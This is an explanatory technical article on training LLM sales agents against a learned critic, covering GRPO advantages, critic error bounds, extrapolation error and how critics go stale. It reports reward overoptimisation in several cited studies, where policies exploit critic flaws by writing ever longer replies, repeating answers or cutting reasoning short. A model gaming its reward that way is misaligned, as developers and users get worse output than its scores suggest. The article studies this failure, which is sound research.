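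The theorem also requires the developer to score replies by $Q^{\pi}$ rather than by their immediate reward. Jiang and colleagues tested how much this matters by running IterPO with a discount factor of 0, so that each label contained only the reward directly after the reply. After four rounds, on negotiation scenarios not used in training, the full method was ahead in four of six tasks, level in one and slightly behind in one. The largest gap was in Deal or No Deal, where two agents divide books, hats and balls. The full method's average return was 0.70, against 0.36 for the immediate-reward version, whose results varied a lot between runs. In Craigslist selling the averages were 0.55 and 0.54, probably because the trained seller closed deals after about one exchange, leaving few later turns to plan for.

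### How GRPO carries out the improvement

Despite its name, IterPO used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO in these experiments. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a language model on mathematics problems. It takes fewer computing resources than PPO because it compares several replies to the same prompt instead of learning an estimate of $V$. IterPO still needs its critic, because the critic's score is the reward.

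For each logged situation, the policy drafts eight replies and the critic gives each one a score $q_i$. Standard GRPO then converts the scores into advantages:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{q_i - \mathrm{mean}(q_1,\dots,q_8)}{\mathrm{std}(q_1,\dots,q_8)}$$

Suppose three drafts score 0.30, one scores 0.26, one 0.22 and three 0.18. The mean is 0.24 and the standard deviation about 0.057. The three best drafts therefore get an advantage of about 1.06, the next two get 0.35 and −0.35, and the three worst get −1.06. Every token in a draft gets that draft's advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

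To keep any one update from going too far, GRPO maximises a clipped objective for each token:

$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the draft. If $c$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good draft by more than 20% brings no further benefit. But this limits only how much the policy changes after writing the latest drafts, so it can still change a lot over a whole round. A round of the Craigslist task provides up to 2,000 situations, so the policy trains on as many as 16,000 drafts that no buyer has answered.

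GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, so the overall level of the scores doesn't matter. If the critic overestimates an eager customer's chance of buying by 0.2 whatever the agent writes, all eight scores and their average rise by 0.2, and the advantages stay the same. A critic can therefore be quite wrong about which customers will buy and still train a good agent, provided it gets the ranking and spacing of replies right within each situation. But a critic might also predict sales well just by recognising eager customers, and be useless for choosing between replies. Good predictions on unseen conversations are thus weaker evidence that a critic is useful for training than they seem.

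Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences, which is riskier. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that when seven of eight replies score the same and one scores higher, the higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, however small the difference is. A score of 0.201 among scores of 0.200 has as much influence as a 1 among zeros. Once a customer has made up their mind, the critic's scores for different replies may differ only through noise, and GRPO will still train on that noise as strongly as on a real difference. Since the policy uses the same weights in every situation, these updates can also make its replies worse in other situations.

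Theory and experiments both support this concern. *RAGEN-2* (2026), on training agents, derives a minimum level of noise in the updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a prompt. In *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the improvement from a GRPO step. The bound has a penalty term that grows without limit as the rewards get closer together. In experiments, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) got better results without the division when a learned model supplied noisy, graded rewards. Removing it made little difference on mathematics problems, where answers were simply marked right or wrong. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found faster improvement without the division in a smaller diagnostic test.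 IterPO's critic gives graded scores learned from a few hundred noisy outcomes, so a developer would probably do better to subtract the average and skip the division.

### How much critic error the guarantee can tolerate

So far the critic's scores have been exact. Theorem C.1 in IterPO allows for an imperfect critic $\hat{Q}$ and imperfect training. It assumes that training maximises the critic's score minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and concludes that the difference $\Delta V$ between the two versions satisfies

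$$\Delta V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\left(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) - \delta_s - 2\epsilon_Q\right).$$

$\epsilon_Q$ is the critic's largest error on any reply in any situation, and $\delta_s$ is how far training falls short of the best achievable objective in situation $s$.

Jiang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 and no KL penalty. If training is perfect ($\delta_s = 0$) and the critic is never wrong by more than 0.05, the right-hand side is 10 × (−0.1) = −1.0. The theorem then guarantees only that version 1 won't be worse by more than 1.0, which is already certain when outcomes lie between 0 and 1.

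If a reply appears in 100 conversations and half of them end in a sale, the standard error of its observed success rate is 0.05, so assuming an error of that size isn't pessimistic.

The bound is somewhat tighter for short conversations. The factor of 10 comes from adding up errors over an endless conversation, but the Craigslist seller writes at most five messages, whose discounted weights add up to about 4.1. This reduces the permitted loss to 0.41. The untrained seller's average return was 0.38, so even this bound allows training to wipe out the entire return. In the worst case, the critic underrates version 0's replies by 0.05 and overrates version 1's by 0.05 at every turn. For instance, it might score a reply worth 0.30 at 0.25 and one worth 0.21 at 0.26, and training would switch to the worse reply. Errors would rarely follow this pattern by chance, but training favors replies that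 the critic overrates.

A better critic would reduce the loss this bound allows, but without the KL term the bound can never guarantee a gain. Even with a perfect critic, its right-hand side is at most zero, because the proof relies only on version 1 scoring no worse than version 0, apart from the training error $\delta_s$, and doesn't use how much better it scores.

Keeping that information gives a more useful condition. Let $\hat{g}(s)$ be the gain according to the critic:

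$$\hat{g}(s) = \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,\hat{Q}(s,a) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat{Q}(s,a)$$

Version 1's true average is at least its measured average minus $\epsilon_Q$. Version 0's true average is at most its measured average plus $\epsilon_Q$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$g(s) \;\ge\; \hat{g}(s) - 2\epsilon_Q.$$

If the gain measured by the critic is more than twice the critic's error in every situation that version 1 reaches, the lemma guarantees that whole conversations improve. For example, if the error is 0.05, the measured gain has to be more than 0.10.

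The measured gain of 0.036 in the kitchen example falls short of that, and would be enough only if the critic's error were below 0.018. The KL version of the theorem requires an even smaller error. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.067$, the 90/10 split would be the best choice and the KL term would be about 0.015, which covers only errors below 0.008.

With only two replies to compare, though, a direct argument gives a stronger result than either bound. The critic's scores for the two replies differ by 0.12, and an error of 0.05 in each score could account for at most 0.10 of that difference. The kitchen question must therefore be the better reply, so sending it more often is an improvement. The factor of two in the general condition covers the worst case, in which the two versions have no replies in common.

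A developer can easily compute the measured gain before deployment by having both versions draft replies to the same situations. The critic's error is much harder to estimate. The measured gain is too high by the average amount that the critic overrates version 1's replies, minus the average amount that it overrates version 0's. The logs show how real customers responded to version 0's replies, so the developer can use them to estimate the second amount but not the first.

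For example, suppose the critic is exact for 99% of version 0's replies and overrates the other 1% by 0.5. Its average error on the logs is only 0.005. But about 8% of groups of eight drafts will contain at least one overrated reply. That reply will often have the highest score in its group, so GRPO will make replies like it more common. If such replies make up 30% of what version 1 writes, the critic will overrate version 1 by 0.15 on average.

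A KL penalty would slow this down. Jiang and colleagues left it out because their runs were stable without it, but stable training doesn't show that the critic's scores were right. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also drops the penalty, but for models whose answers are checked by a fixed rule, which works equally well on new and old answers. The paper explains that the penalty helps when the reward comes from a model trained on the earlier policy's data, and IterPO's critic is such a model.

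### Why the critic follows the current policy

A developer might prefer to skip the gradual approach and estimate $Q^*(s,a)$, the return after reply $a$ if the best possible policy wrote everything that followed. With an accurate $Q^*$, a single round of training would be enough. The standard label for learning it is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and the maximum is over all replies the agent could send there.

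Jiang and colleagues estimate $Q^{\pi}$ rather than $Q^*$ for two reasons. First, learning $Q^*$ requires finding the highest-value reply. No one can list every possible reply, so this would take another optimisation, such as a further run of PPO. Second, and more importantly, learning $Q^*$ means repeating that optimisation many times on the same data. Each repetition moves the policy further towards replies that the data don't contain, so a fixed dataset can support only a few. They therefore improve the policy once and then collect new conversations.

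*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared one round of policy improvement with repeated rounds on fixed datasets of simulated robot movements. The one-round method estimated $Q$ for the policy that had produced the data and improved on that policy once. The repeated method went on to estimate $Q$ for each new policy from the same data and improve again. With data from a moderately good policy, the one-round method scored higher on a hopping task (83.3 versus 53.0) and a walking task (85.6 versus 75.9).

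Brandfonbrener and colleagues found two causes. First, as the policy moves away from the one that produced the data, the data contain less information about it. Second, each improvement shifts the policy towards actions that $Q$ overestimates, the next estimate spreads these errors to earlier situations, and the following improvement exploits them further. To separate the two causes, they trained new Q-functions on a fresh sample from the original policy. These no longer overestimated systematically, but their squared error still tended to grow as the policy being evaluated moved further away. This suggests that collecting more of version 0's conversations isn't enough to solve the problem, and that a firm also needs conversations written by version 1.

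Repeated improvement did beat a single step on some of the data collected with random actions, for example by 13.7 to 6.9 on a running task. Such data cover many possible actions, and the policy that produced them is so poor that one improvement doesn't get far. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend a single step when the original policy is already fairly good but its data are narrow. That describes most deployed LLM agents, although the experiments used simulated robots, which are very different from sales conversations.

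Judging replies by how the current policy would continue has a drawback, because some replies work well only with better follow-ups than that policy writes. Suppose that with version 0's clumsy follow-ups, offering a free home visit leads to a sale 10% of the time and asking about the kitchen 15% of the time. With good follow-ups, the rates would be 40% for the home visit and 20% for the kitchen question. The first critic will correctly score the kitchen question higher, and training will make the home visit rarer while improving the follow-ups. The second critic could then learn that the home visit is better, but only if version 1 still offers it often enough for the logs to include the results.

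Jiang and colleagues suggest keeping replies varied during data collection by instructing the model to adopt a randomly chosen tone, length or use of emoji. But those conversations would not come from the policy the firm wants to evaluate, so simple Monte Carlo labels would estimate the wrong $Q$. The firm would need a TD method to correct for the difference.

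## Why can a critic be wrong about replies it has never seen?

A critic produces a score for any reply, even one that no customer has ever received. If the logs contain many similar replies, the score reflects what happened after them. If they contain none, the critic extrapolates from a pattern it learned from other replies, and the logs can't show whether that pattern holds for the new one.

### An example with three replies

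Suppose the renovation firm's assistant sends one closing message, and the customer then buys or leaves. Version 0 sends one of two replies. Reply A answers the customer's last question, and 50% of the customers who get it buy. Reply B also suggests a home visit, and 60% of those who get it buy. These rates are far higher than in real sales, to keep the arithmetic simple. Version 0 sends A 70% of the time and B 30%, so its value is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.53.

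The logs contain enough conversations for the critic to learn both rates exactly, but no examples of reply C, which suggests the visit three times. The critic extrapolates from A and B, where each suggestion adds 0.10, and scores C at 0.80. Real customers find C pushy, and only 20% of them buy.

Training against this critic produces version 1, which mostly sends C:

| Reply | Version 0 sends it | Version 1 sends it | Critic's score | True success rate |
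|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The critic's scores give version 1 an estimated value of 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76, but its true value is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.28. The firm expects sales to rise by 43%, but they fall by 47%. Testing the critic on version 0's conversations, even ones kept out of training, would not have revealed the problem, because its error on them is zero.

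Deploying version 1 reveals the mistake. In 400 conversations, about 320 customers get C and about 64 of them buy. That is a success rate of about 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.02, so a score of 0.80 is no longer plausible. The firm loses about 100 sales in the process, since version 1 makes 112 and version 0 would have made 212 in the same number of conversations.

The next critic may still go wrong if it learns only from the new conversations, as IterPO's critic does. In those conversations, B succeeds at a rate of 0.60 and C at 0.20, which fits a pattern where each mention of a visit lowers the success rate by 0.20. The critic would then predict 0.80 for A, which doesn't mention a visit. Keeping version 0's logs would prevent this second mistake. A critic built on a language model has a similar problem, although it won't extrapolate along a single straight line. Many patterns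 fit the logged replies equally well but give different predictions for other replies.

GRPO can only reinforce replies that the policy writes, but a language model gives almost any sensible reply some small probability. In a Craigslist round with 2,000 logged replies and 16,000 drafts, a reply with a probability of 0.02% has a 67% chance of being missing from the logs and a 96% chance of appearing at least once among the drafts. If the critic overrates that reply, training makes it more common.

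### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error, in which a learned Q-function gives unrealistic values to combinations of situation and action that are missing from the data. They studied batch reinforcement learning, another name for offline training, and gave several related causes. The data may contain nothing like the action, as with reply C, or too few of its possible outcomes to average accurately. Training also mostly reduces the error on actions that are common in the data, so the network may be inaccurate on the rare actions that a new policy prefers.

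Developers can partly correct for that last cause by giving more weight to the logged replies that the new policy favours. To match version 1, they would weight each logged reply by its new probability divided by its old one, which is 0 for A and 0.67 for B. Weighting can't make up for C, because the logs contain no examples of it.

In Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, the error also affected the labels, because TD labels include the critic's own estimate for the next reply. If the next reply comes from version 1, that estimate is 0.76. With a discount factor of 0.95, the earlier reply gets a label of 0.72 instead of the correct 0.27. IterPO's Monte Carlo labels don't include the critic's estimates, so its critic extrapolates only when it scores the drafts.

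A deployed agent's logs often come from a single policy, which makes the problem worse. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested algorithms on such data and found that standard off-policy algorithms did badly, and that even existing algorithms designed for fixed datasets failed to outperform the policy that had produced the data. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe a similar limit on learning from recorded demonstrations, which is that an agent can't find out where other behaviour would have led without further interaction.

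Collecting more conversations from version 0 would make the scores for A and B more precise, but it would still provide no evidence about C. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show how little extra data can add even in an idealised model. In their model, each possible reply has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons between pairs of replies involves at most $2M$ replies. Nothing distinguishes the remaining replies from average ones, so choosing one of them brings no expected gain. If a reply suits a given prompt with probability $p$, the gain over an average reply is at most

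$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

With $p$ at 1%, this limits the gain to 2.5 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and 3.9 with 100,000, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by less than 60%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judges. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements, and measured the best true score they could reach by optimising against each one. For the smallest model, a curve based on the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on $\log M$ itself explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

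The model is too pessimistic in assuming that a tested reply provides no information about similar ones, since real critics do generalise, often correctly. It also assumes that developers choose which replies to compare without knowing anything about their quality. But in batch online training, each round's data come from a policy that already favours promising replies, a case that Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

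### Four changes that make a critic inaccurate

A critic that was accurate for version 0 can become inaccurate because of new replies, new situations, new follow-ups or changes in the customers. Each of these changes shows up in different data.

**New replies.** Reply C is an example of this. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, measure coverage with two ratios, one for replies and one for situations:

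$$C_a = \max_{s,a}\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad C_s = \max_{s}\frac{d_{\pi'}(s)}{d_{\pi}(s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that produced the training data, $\pi'$ is the policy to compare it with, and $d_{\pi}(s)$ is how often $\pi$ reaches situation $s$ at a given turn. Their guarantee multiplies the average squared error on the training data by both ratios.

Suppose version 0 had sent C 1% of the time, and the critic was exact for the other replies but still 0.60 too high for C. Its average squared error would be 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036 on version 0's replies and 0.80 × 0.36 = 0.288 on version 1's. The second error is 80 times the first because version 1 is 80 times as likely to send C. If version 0 never sends C, the ratio of these probabilities is infinite and the guarantee puts no limit on the critic's error on version 1's replies. IterPO's error bound avoids these ratios only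 by assuming a limit on the critic's error for every possible reply.

**New situations.** If the conversation continues after C, some customers will complain about the pressure. Version 0 rarely had to answer such complaints, so the critic has no reliable basis for scoring any reply to them, including replies that worked well elsewhere.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues tested how unfamiliar histories affect training, using a language model as a simulated user. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only the last reply of each conversation. The current model always wrote the drafts of that reply, but the earlier turns came either from an existing dataset or from the current model's own conversations with the simulated user. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's replies with the original model's. With an algorithm called REBEL, the model trained on histories from the dataset won 60.0% of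 comparisons at the first turn and 48.4% at the fifth. The model trained on its own histories won 55.2% at the first turn and 57.8% at the fifth.

With two other algorithms, training on the model's own histories raised the fifth-turn score by 3.6 points, compared with 9.4 for REBEL. Each figure comes from 500 test conversations, giving a standard error of about 2.2 points. A single gain of 3.6 could be due to chance, but all three algorithms showed a gain. The experiment measured the trained policies' performance, not a critic's accuracy, so it supports the general concern without showing how large a critic's errors would be.

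**New follow-ups.** A familiar reply can change in value when the agent's later replies change, even if its wording and the situation stay the same. Suppose half of the customers who get B ask for a quote. Version 0 sends an itemised quote, and 80% of these customers buy. Of the customers who don't ask, 40% buy, so B has a value of 0.60. If version 1 sends only a rough total and 50% of those who ask buy, B's value falls to 0.45.

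The critic's score of 0.60 was correct for version 0, and more of version 0's conversations would only confirm it. Using this score in the first round of training does no harm, by the policy improvement theorem. The firm makes an error if it uses the score to forecast version 1's sales, or trains version 2 against the same critic.

**Changes in the customers.** Jiang and colleagues treat the customer as a fixed process, in which the same conversation and reply always give the same probabilities for what happens next. Real customers change for reasons unrelated to the agent. If a competitor cuts its prices, B's success rate might fall from 0.60 to 0.50 while version 0 is still running. A fall that affects A and B equally does not harm training, because GRPO only compares replies with each other. But training is harmed when customers change their response to some replies more than others, for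 instance because home visits have gained a bad reputation.

An A/B test helps separate this last cause from the other three, because some customers still get version 0. If the critic's predictions are wrong for new conversations with version 0, the customers have probably changed. If the predictions are right for version 0 but wrong for version 1, the cause is more likely to be version 1's replies, the situations they lead to, or its follow-ups.

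### Why training favours the critic's mistakes

A reply can get a high score because it is good or because the critic overrates it. Training makes high-scoring replies more common in either case, so it selects for errors as well as for quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest version of this. Suppose a reply's score is its true value $X$ plus an independent error $Z$ that averages zero, and both are normally distributed. The expected true value of a reply with score $\hat{x}$ is then

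$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x}-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If drafts have an average true value of 0.50, and both the true values and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, then on average half of any score's distance from 0.50 is error. The highest-scoring of eight drafts will score about 0.60 on average and be worth about 0.55. The critic's errors average zero over all the drafts, but it overrates this top draft, which training favours most, by about 0.05 on average. Choosing from 1,000 drafts would raise the average score to 0.73 and the average true value to 0.61. Stronger selection still helps here, but it raises the true value by only about half as much as the score.

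A critic's errors tend to be larger for unfamiliar replies, so choosing the reply with the highest score can favor a worse one. Suppose the critic correctly scores a familiar reply at 0.60. It also scores 50 unfamiliar replies that are each worth 0.40, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.15. The highest of these 50 scores will be about 0.74 on average, so training will usually prefer a reply that is worse by 0.20. Adding more unfamiliar replies would raise the expected top score, but the reply that received it would still be worth 0.40.

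Fujimoto and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an agent on a million steps from an expert controlling a simulated robot. All the recorded behaviour was good, but the agent soon learned to take actions the expert would not have taken, because its Q-function overestimated their value. Its value estimates then grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. As they optimised replies against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and later fell.

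One of their methods was to draw $n$ replies and keep the one with the highest score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the true score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to make an accurate prediction for 60,000.

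Simple random error can't explain the fall, because in the earlier formula a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mainly blame replies outside the reward model's training data. For example, they suggest that longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to prefer length without limit. Reply C benefits from a similar mistake.

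In the same study, four passes over the same comparisons gave no better true score than one pass, whereas four times as many comparisons gave a much better one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also calculated what fresh data in each round should achieve. For reinforcement learning, their formula was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and every new reward model has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the total is

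$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The benefit of working in $k$ rounds is $\beta d \log k$, so going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen. The rounds don't change $\alpha$, so the loss from selecting on random error remains. This calculation relied on simplifying assumptions and was not tested. A critic trained on 400 noisy outcomes would also have much more random error than a reward model trained on 90,000 consistent labels.

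### Which mistakes new data correct

When a critic overrates a reply, the next version of the agent sends it more often, and fresh data on customers' reactions corrects the score. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful when an agent collects its own data, because they lead it to try actions whose value is uncertain. With a fixed dataset, the agent can't try those actions, so the errors remain.

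In one of their experiments, two agents used the same algorithm to learn to make a simulated one-legged robot hop. Both learned at the same time from the same data, but only one controlled the robot that produced it. The agent without control did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable while the other agent's were stable. The data included tests of the controlling agent's preferred actions, but not of the other agent's.

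Underestimates are much harder to correct. Suppose a fourth closing message, D, offers a fixed price and would succeed 75% of the time, but the critic scores it at 0.40. Version 1 doesn't send D, so its 400 conversations provide no direct evidence about it, and the score will rise only if results for similar replies happen to raise it. Once the firm has dropped C, it will settle on B and make 60 fewer sales in every 400 conversations than it would with D. After two rounds, this loss will exceed the one-time loss of about 100 sales from the mistake about C, but it will never appear in the sales figures.

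Bad luck can have the same effect on a reply that customers did receive. If a reply with a true success rate of 60% appears in only 10 conversations, there is about a 5% chance that it leads to three sales or fewer. A critic based only on these results would score the reply at 0.30 or below, and the next version would stop sending it, so no new results would correct the score. A reply that was lucky in its first 10 conversations would stay in use, and later results would lower its score. The lasting errors about replies already sent therefore tend to be underestimates. Pooling similar replies reduces this problem, but a few bad results can then make the critic underrate the whole group.

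One round of new data doesn't eliminate overestimates either. Training on customers' reactions to C may lower the critic's scores for all pushy messages, but there are far more possible replies than any firm can test, and the next critic may overrate something else. That error will at least show up in the following round's sales. But to find an underrated reply like D, a developer has to make the agent send some replies that the critic scores poorly, and most of those will probably be poor replies.

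## How quickly do critics go out of date in practice?

Published measurements vary widely. A reward model that Meta trained in September 2024 lost most of its advantage over guessing on the next batch of data, less than a month later. By contrast, two models that judge answers to maths problems continued to work well while a policy trained against them for 100 steps or more. The difference affects cost, because a firm needs far fewer rounds if its critic lasts for months rather than weeks.

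### Meta's reward models on later data

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta tested four reward models on four batches of human preferences from late 2024. Each model had trained on all the preference data up to its date. In each comparison, an annotator had picked the better of two replies to the same conversation. Accuracy is how often the reward model picks the same reply, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for static chats, in which annotators judged replies to existing conversations:

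| Model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| 18 October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| 18 November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| 29 December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September model kept only a quarter to a third of its advantage over guessing. It kept even less on interactive chats, in which annotators talked to a character and judged its replies turn by turn. Its accuracy there fell from 0.608 on its own batch to 0.503, 0.500 and 0.513 on the next three.

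Retraining restored the lost accuracy each time. Adding the December batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch from 0.619 to 0.742 for static chats and from 0.546 to 0.669 for interactive ones. The December model also did at least as well on the September batch as the September model had. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes this to annotation guidelines that stayed nearly the same, so that old and new labels didn't contradict each other. IterPO doesn't get this benefit because it discards data from earlier rounds when it refits its critic.

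The September model lost its accuracy all at once, and did no worse on the December batch than on the October one. Gradual changes in the policy don't seem to fully explain this, because accuracy should then have kept falling as Meta released new versions. Adding the October data to the training set didn't improve accuracy on the November batch either (0.557 against 0.558). Each batch seems to reflect preferences that a model could learn only from that batch.

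Several things besides the change in policy could have caused this drop. Meta changed some of its questions to annotators in response to user feedback, new features and observed failures. It added image generation after the public launch in July 2024, and the users and their conversations may have changed too. Some of the compared replies came from a pool of different policies and others were rewrites by a prompted model, so a batch doesn't represent a single version of the agent. *CharacterFlywheel* also doesn't specify whether Meta excluded the test comparisons in a model's own batch from that model's training data. If it didn't, memorisation could explain part of the drop.

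The September model was barely better than guessing in October, whatever the cause. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because smaller policy updates would help if changes in the policy were responsible, but would do nothing about new annotation questions or new users.

### A frozen reward that favoured long replies

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of freezing and refitting a reward model. The reward model is a discriminator, a small classifier trained to distinguish expert answers from the policy's own replies. The expert answers came from another language model, GPT-5.1, with special instructions. The discriminator uses eight features of a reply: its length, five measures of its topic, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a third model. The more a reply resembles an expert answer on these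 features, the higher its reward.

Wiliński and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter policy that had already learned to imitate expert answers and trained it for 1,250 steps against a frozen discriminator. Its average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the expert answers averaged 532. The frozen discriminator gave higher scores to longer replies, so training pushed the policy towards writing them.

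On test prompts, the discriminator's AUC (area under the curve) fell to 0.076. AUC here is the probability that the discriminator scores a randomly chosen expert answer higher than a randomly chosen reply from the policy. By the end, the discriminator scored the policy's reply higher in about 92% of such pairs.

In a second run, Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting the discriminator, giving half the weight to the original data and half to recent replies with matching expert answers. Replies grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the AUC ended near 0.54. A separate language model compared the policies with the original model, which had no imitation training. Leaving out ties, it preferred the refitted run's policy 85.8% of the time and the frozen run's 58.1%. It preferred the policy that had only imitated the experts 79.0% of the time, so training against the frozen reward left the policy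 worse than imitation alone.

An AUC of 0.076 isn't directly comparable with Meta's accuracies. The policy was trained to imitate an expert, and perfect imitation would have lowered the AUC only to 0.5. A value far below 0.5 means that the policy had learned to produce answers the discriminator usually scored higher than real expert answers. The discriminator was also barely better than chance to begin with, since the refitted run's AUC was only 0.52 at its first measurement.

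Freezing the discriminator did much less harm in other runs. When the policy started from the original model, replies did not get longer in the same way, and a direct comparison of the frozen and refitted versions was inconclusive. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the policy that started from imitation scored 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with a refitted one, so removing one exploitable feature worked almost as well as continual refitting.

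Refitting was also unusually easy in this experiment, because the discriminator's training labels record only who wrote each reply, which is known as soon as the policy generates one. Refitting a sales critic on new replies requires waiting for customers to respond to them.

### Ranking and calibration

A critic can become inaccurate in two ways that have different consequences. It can stop scoring better replies above worse ones (a loss of ranking accuracy), or its scores can stop matching actual success rates (a loss of calibration).

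If a critic overrates every reply in a situation by the same amount, it is no longer calibrated but still ranks them in the same order. The error has no effect on GRPO training, but it inflates sales forecasts and can let bad replies pass a fixed score threshold. Conversely, a critic that gives every reply the firm's average success rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for training.

Ranking and calibration can both change during training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured them separately in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a critic on about 563,000 attempts at maths problems, labelled by an automatic answer checker. They then froze the critic and used it as the only reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its length-corrected score passed a fixed threshold, and 0 otherwise.

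During training, Li and colleagues periodically scored the policy's latest attempts with the frozen critic and compared the scores with the checker's verdicts. They measured agreement by AUC, the probability that a correct attempt scores above an incorrect one. AUC showed no significant trend over 310 steps in the two runs they tested that used only the critic's thresholded reward.

The critic's calibration did drift. The best threshold on its raw score moved between 0.33 and 0.64 across the stable runs. At the start, the share of attempts counted as correct was about 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher under the reward than under the checker. By step 300, the gap had grown to about five points.

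The stable ranking is evidence that a frozen critic need not quickly become useless, but this AUC is an easy test because it pools attempts at different problems. A critic can do well just by recognising which problems are hard. When Li and colleagues showed the critic only the first 256 tokens of each attempt, its pooled AUC was 0.958, but its AUC for attempts at the same problem was 0.526, close to guessing. With up to 5,120 tokens, the two figures were 0.979 and 0.843. The pooled AUC could therefore stay flat while the critic gets worse at choosing between replies to the same prompt, which is the ability that training needs. Meta's accuracy figures measure that ability directly, because both replies in a comparison answer the same conversation.

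The experiment also favoured the critic in two ways. Li and colleagues took the policy from step 700 of an earlier training run and the critic from step 800, so the critic had already learned from slightly later versions of the policy. The policy also changed little afterwards. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 40.0% to 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on the checker's verdicts.

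### When the same critic failed

The threshold was important. In another run, Li and colleagues used the length-corrected score itself as the reward, so a higher score always earned a higher reward. Accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems rose from about 21% to 29.2%, higher than in any run with the answer checker, and then fell to 16.2%. The policy wrote longer and longer attempts and repeated its answer dozens of times. The share of attempts that finished within the token limit fell from 36% at step 80 to 2% at step 250, while the pooled AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.932.

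The critic's ranking worsened only slightly, even though its accuracy fell sharply. Li and colleagues explain that the critic had been trained on a different mix of attempts and now had to judge almost only unfinished ones. A developer who watched only the pooled AUC might not have noticed the drop in accuracy.

Calibration can fail quickly. In an earlier run, the reward was an earlier critic's raw score, with no correction for length. Within 100 steps, attempts became 73% shorter, and the average score went from 0.19 to 0.70 above the true success rate. The policy had learned to stop reasoning because that critic gave shorter answers higher scores.

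### A judge that stayed calibrated

The most favourable result comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026). Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, which built the judge they tested, a 26-billion-parameter model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers that four other language models gave to maths problems, froze it, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it for 100 steps.

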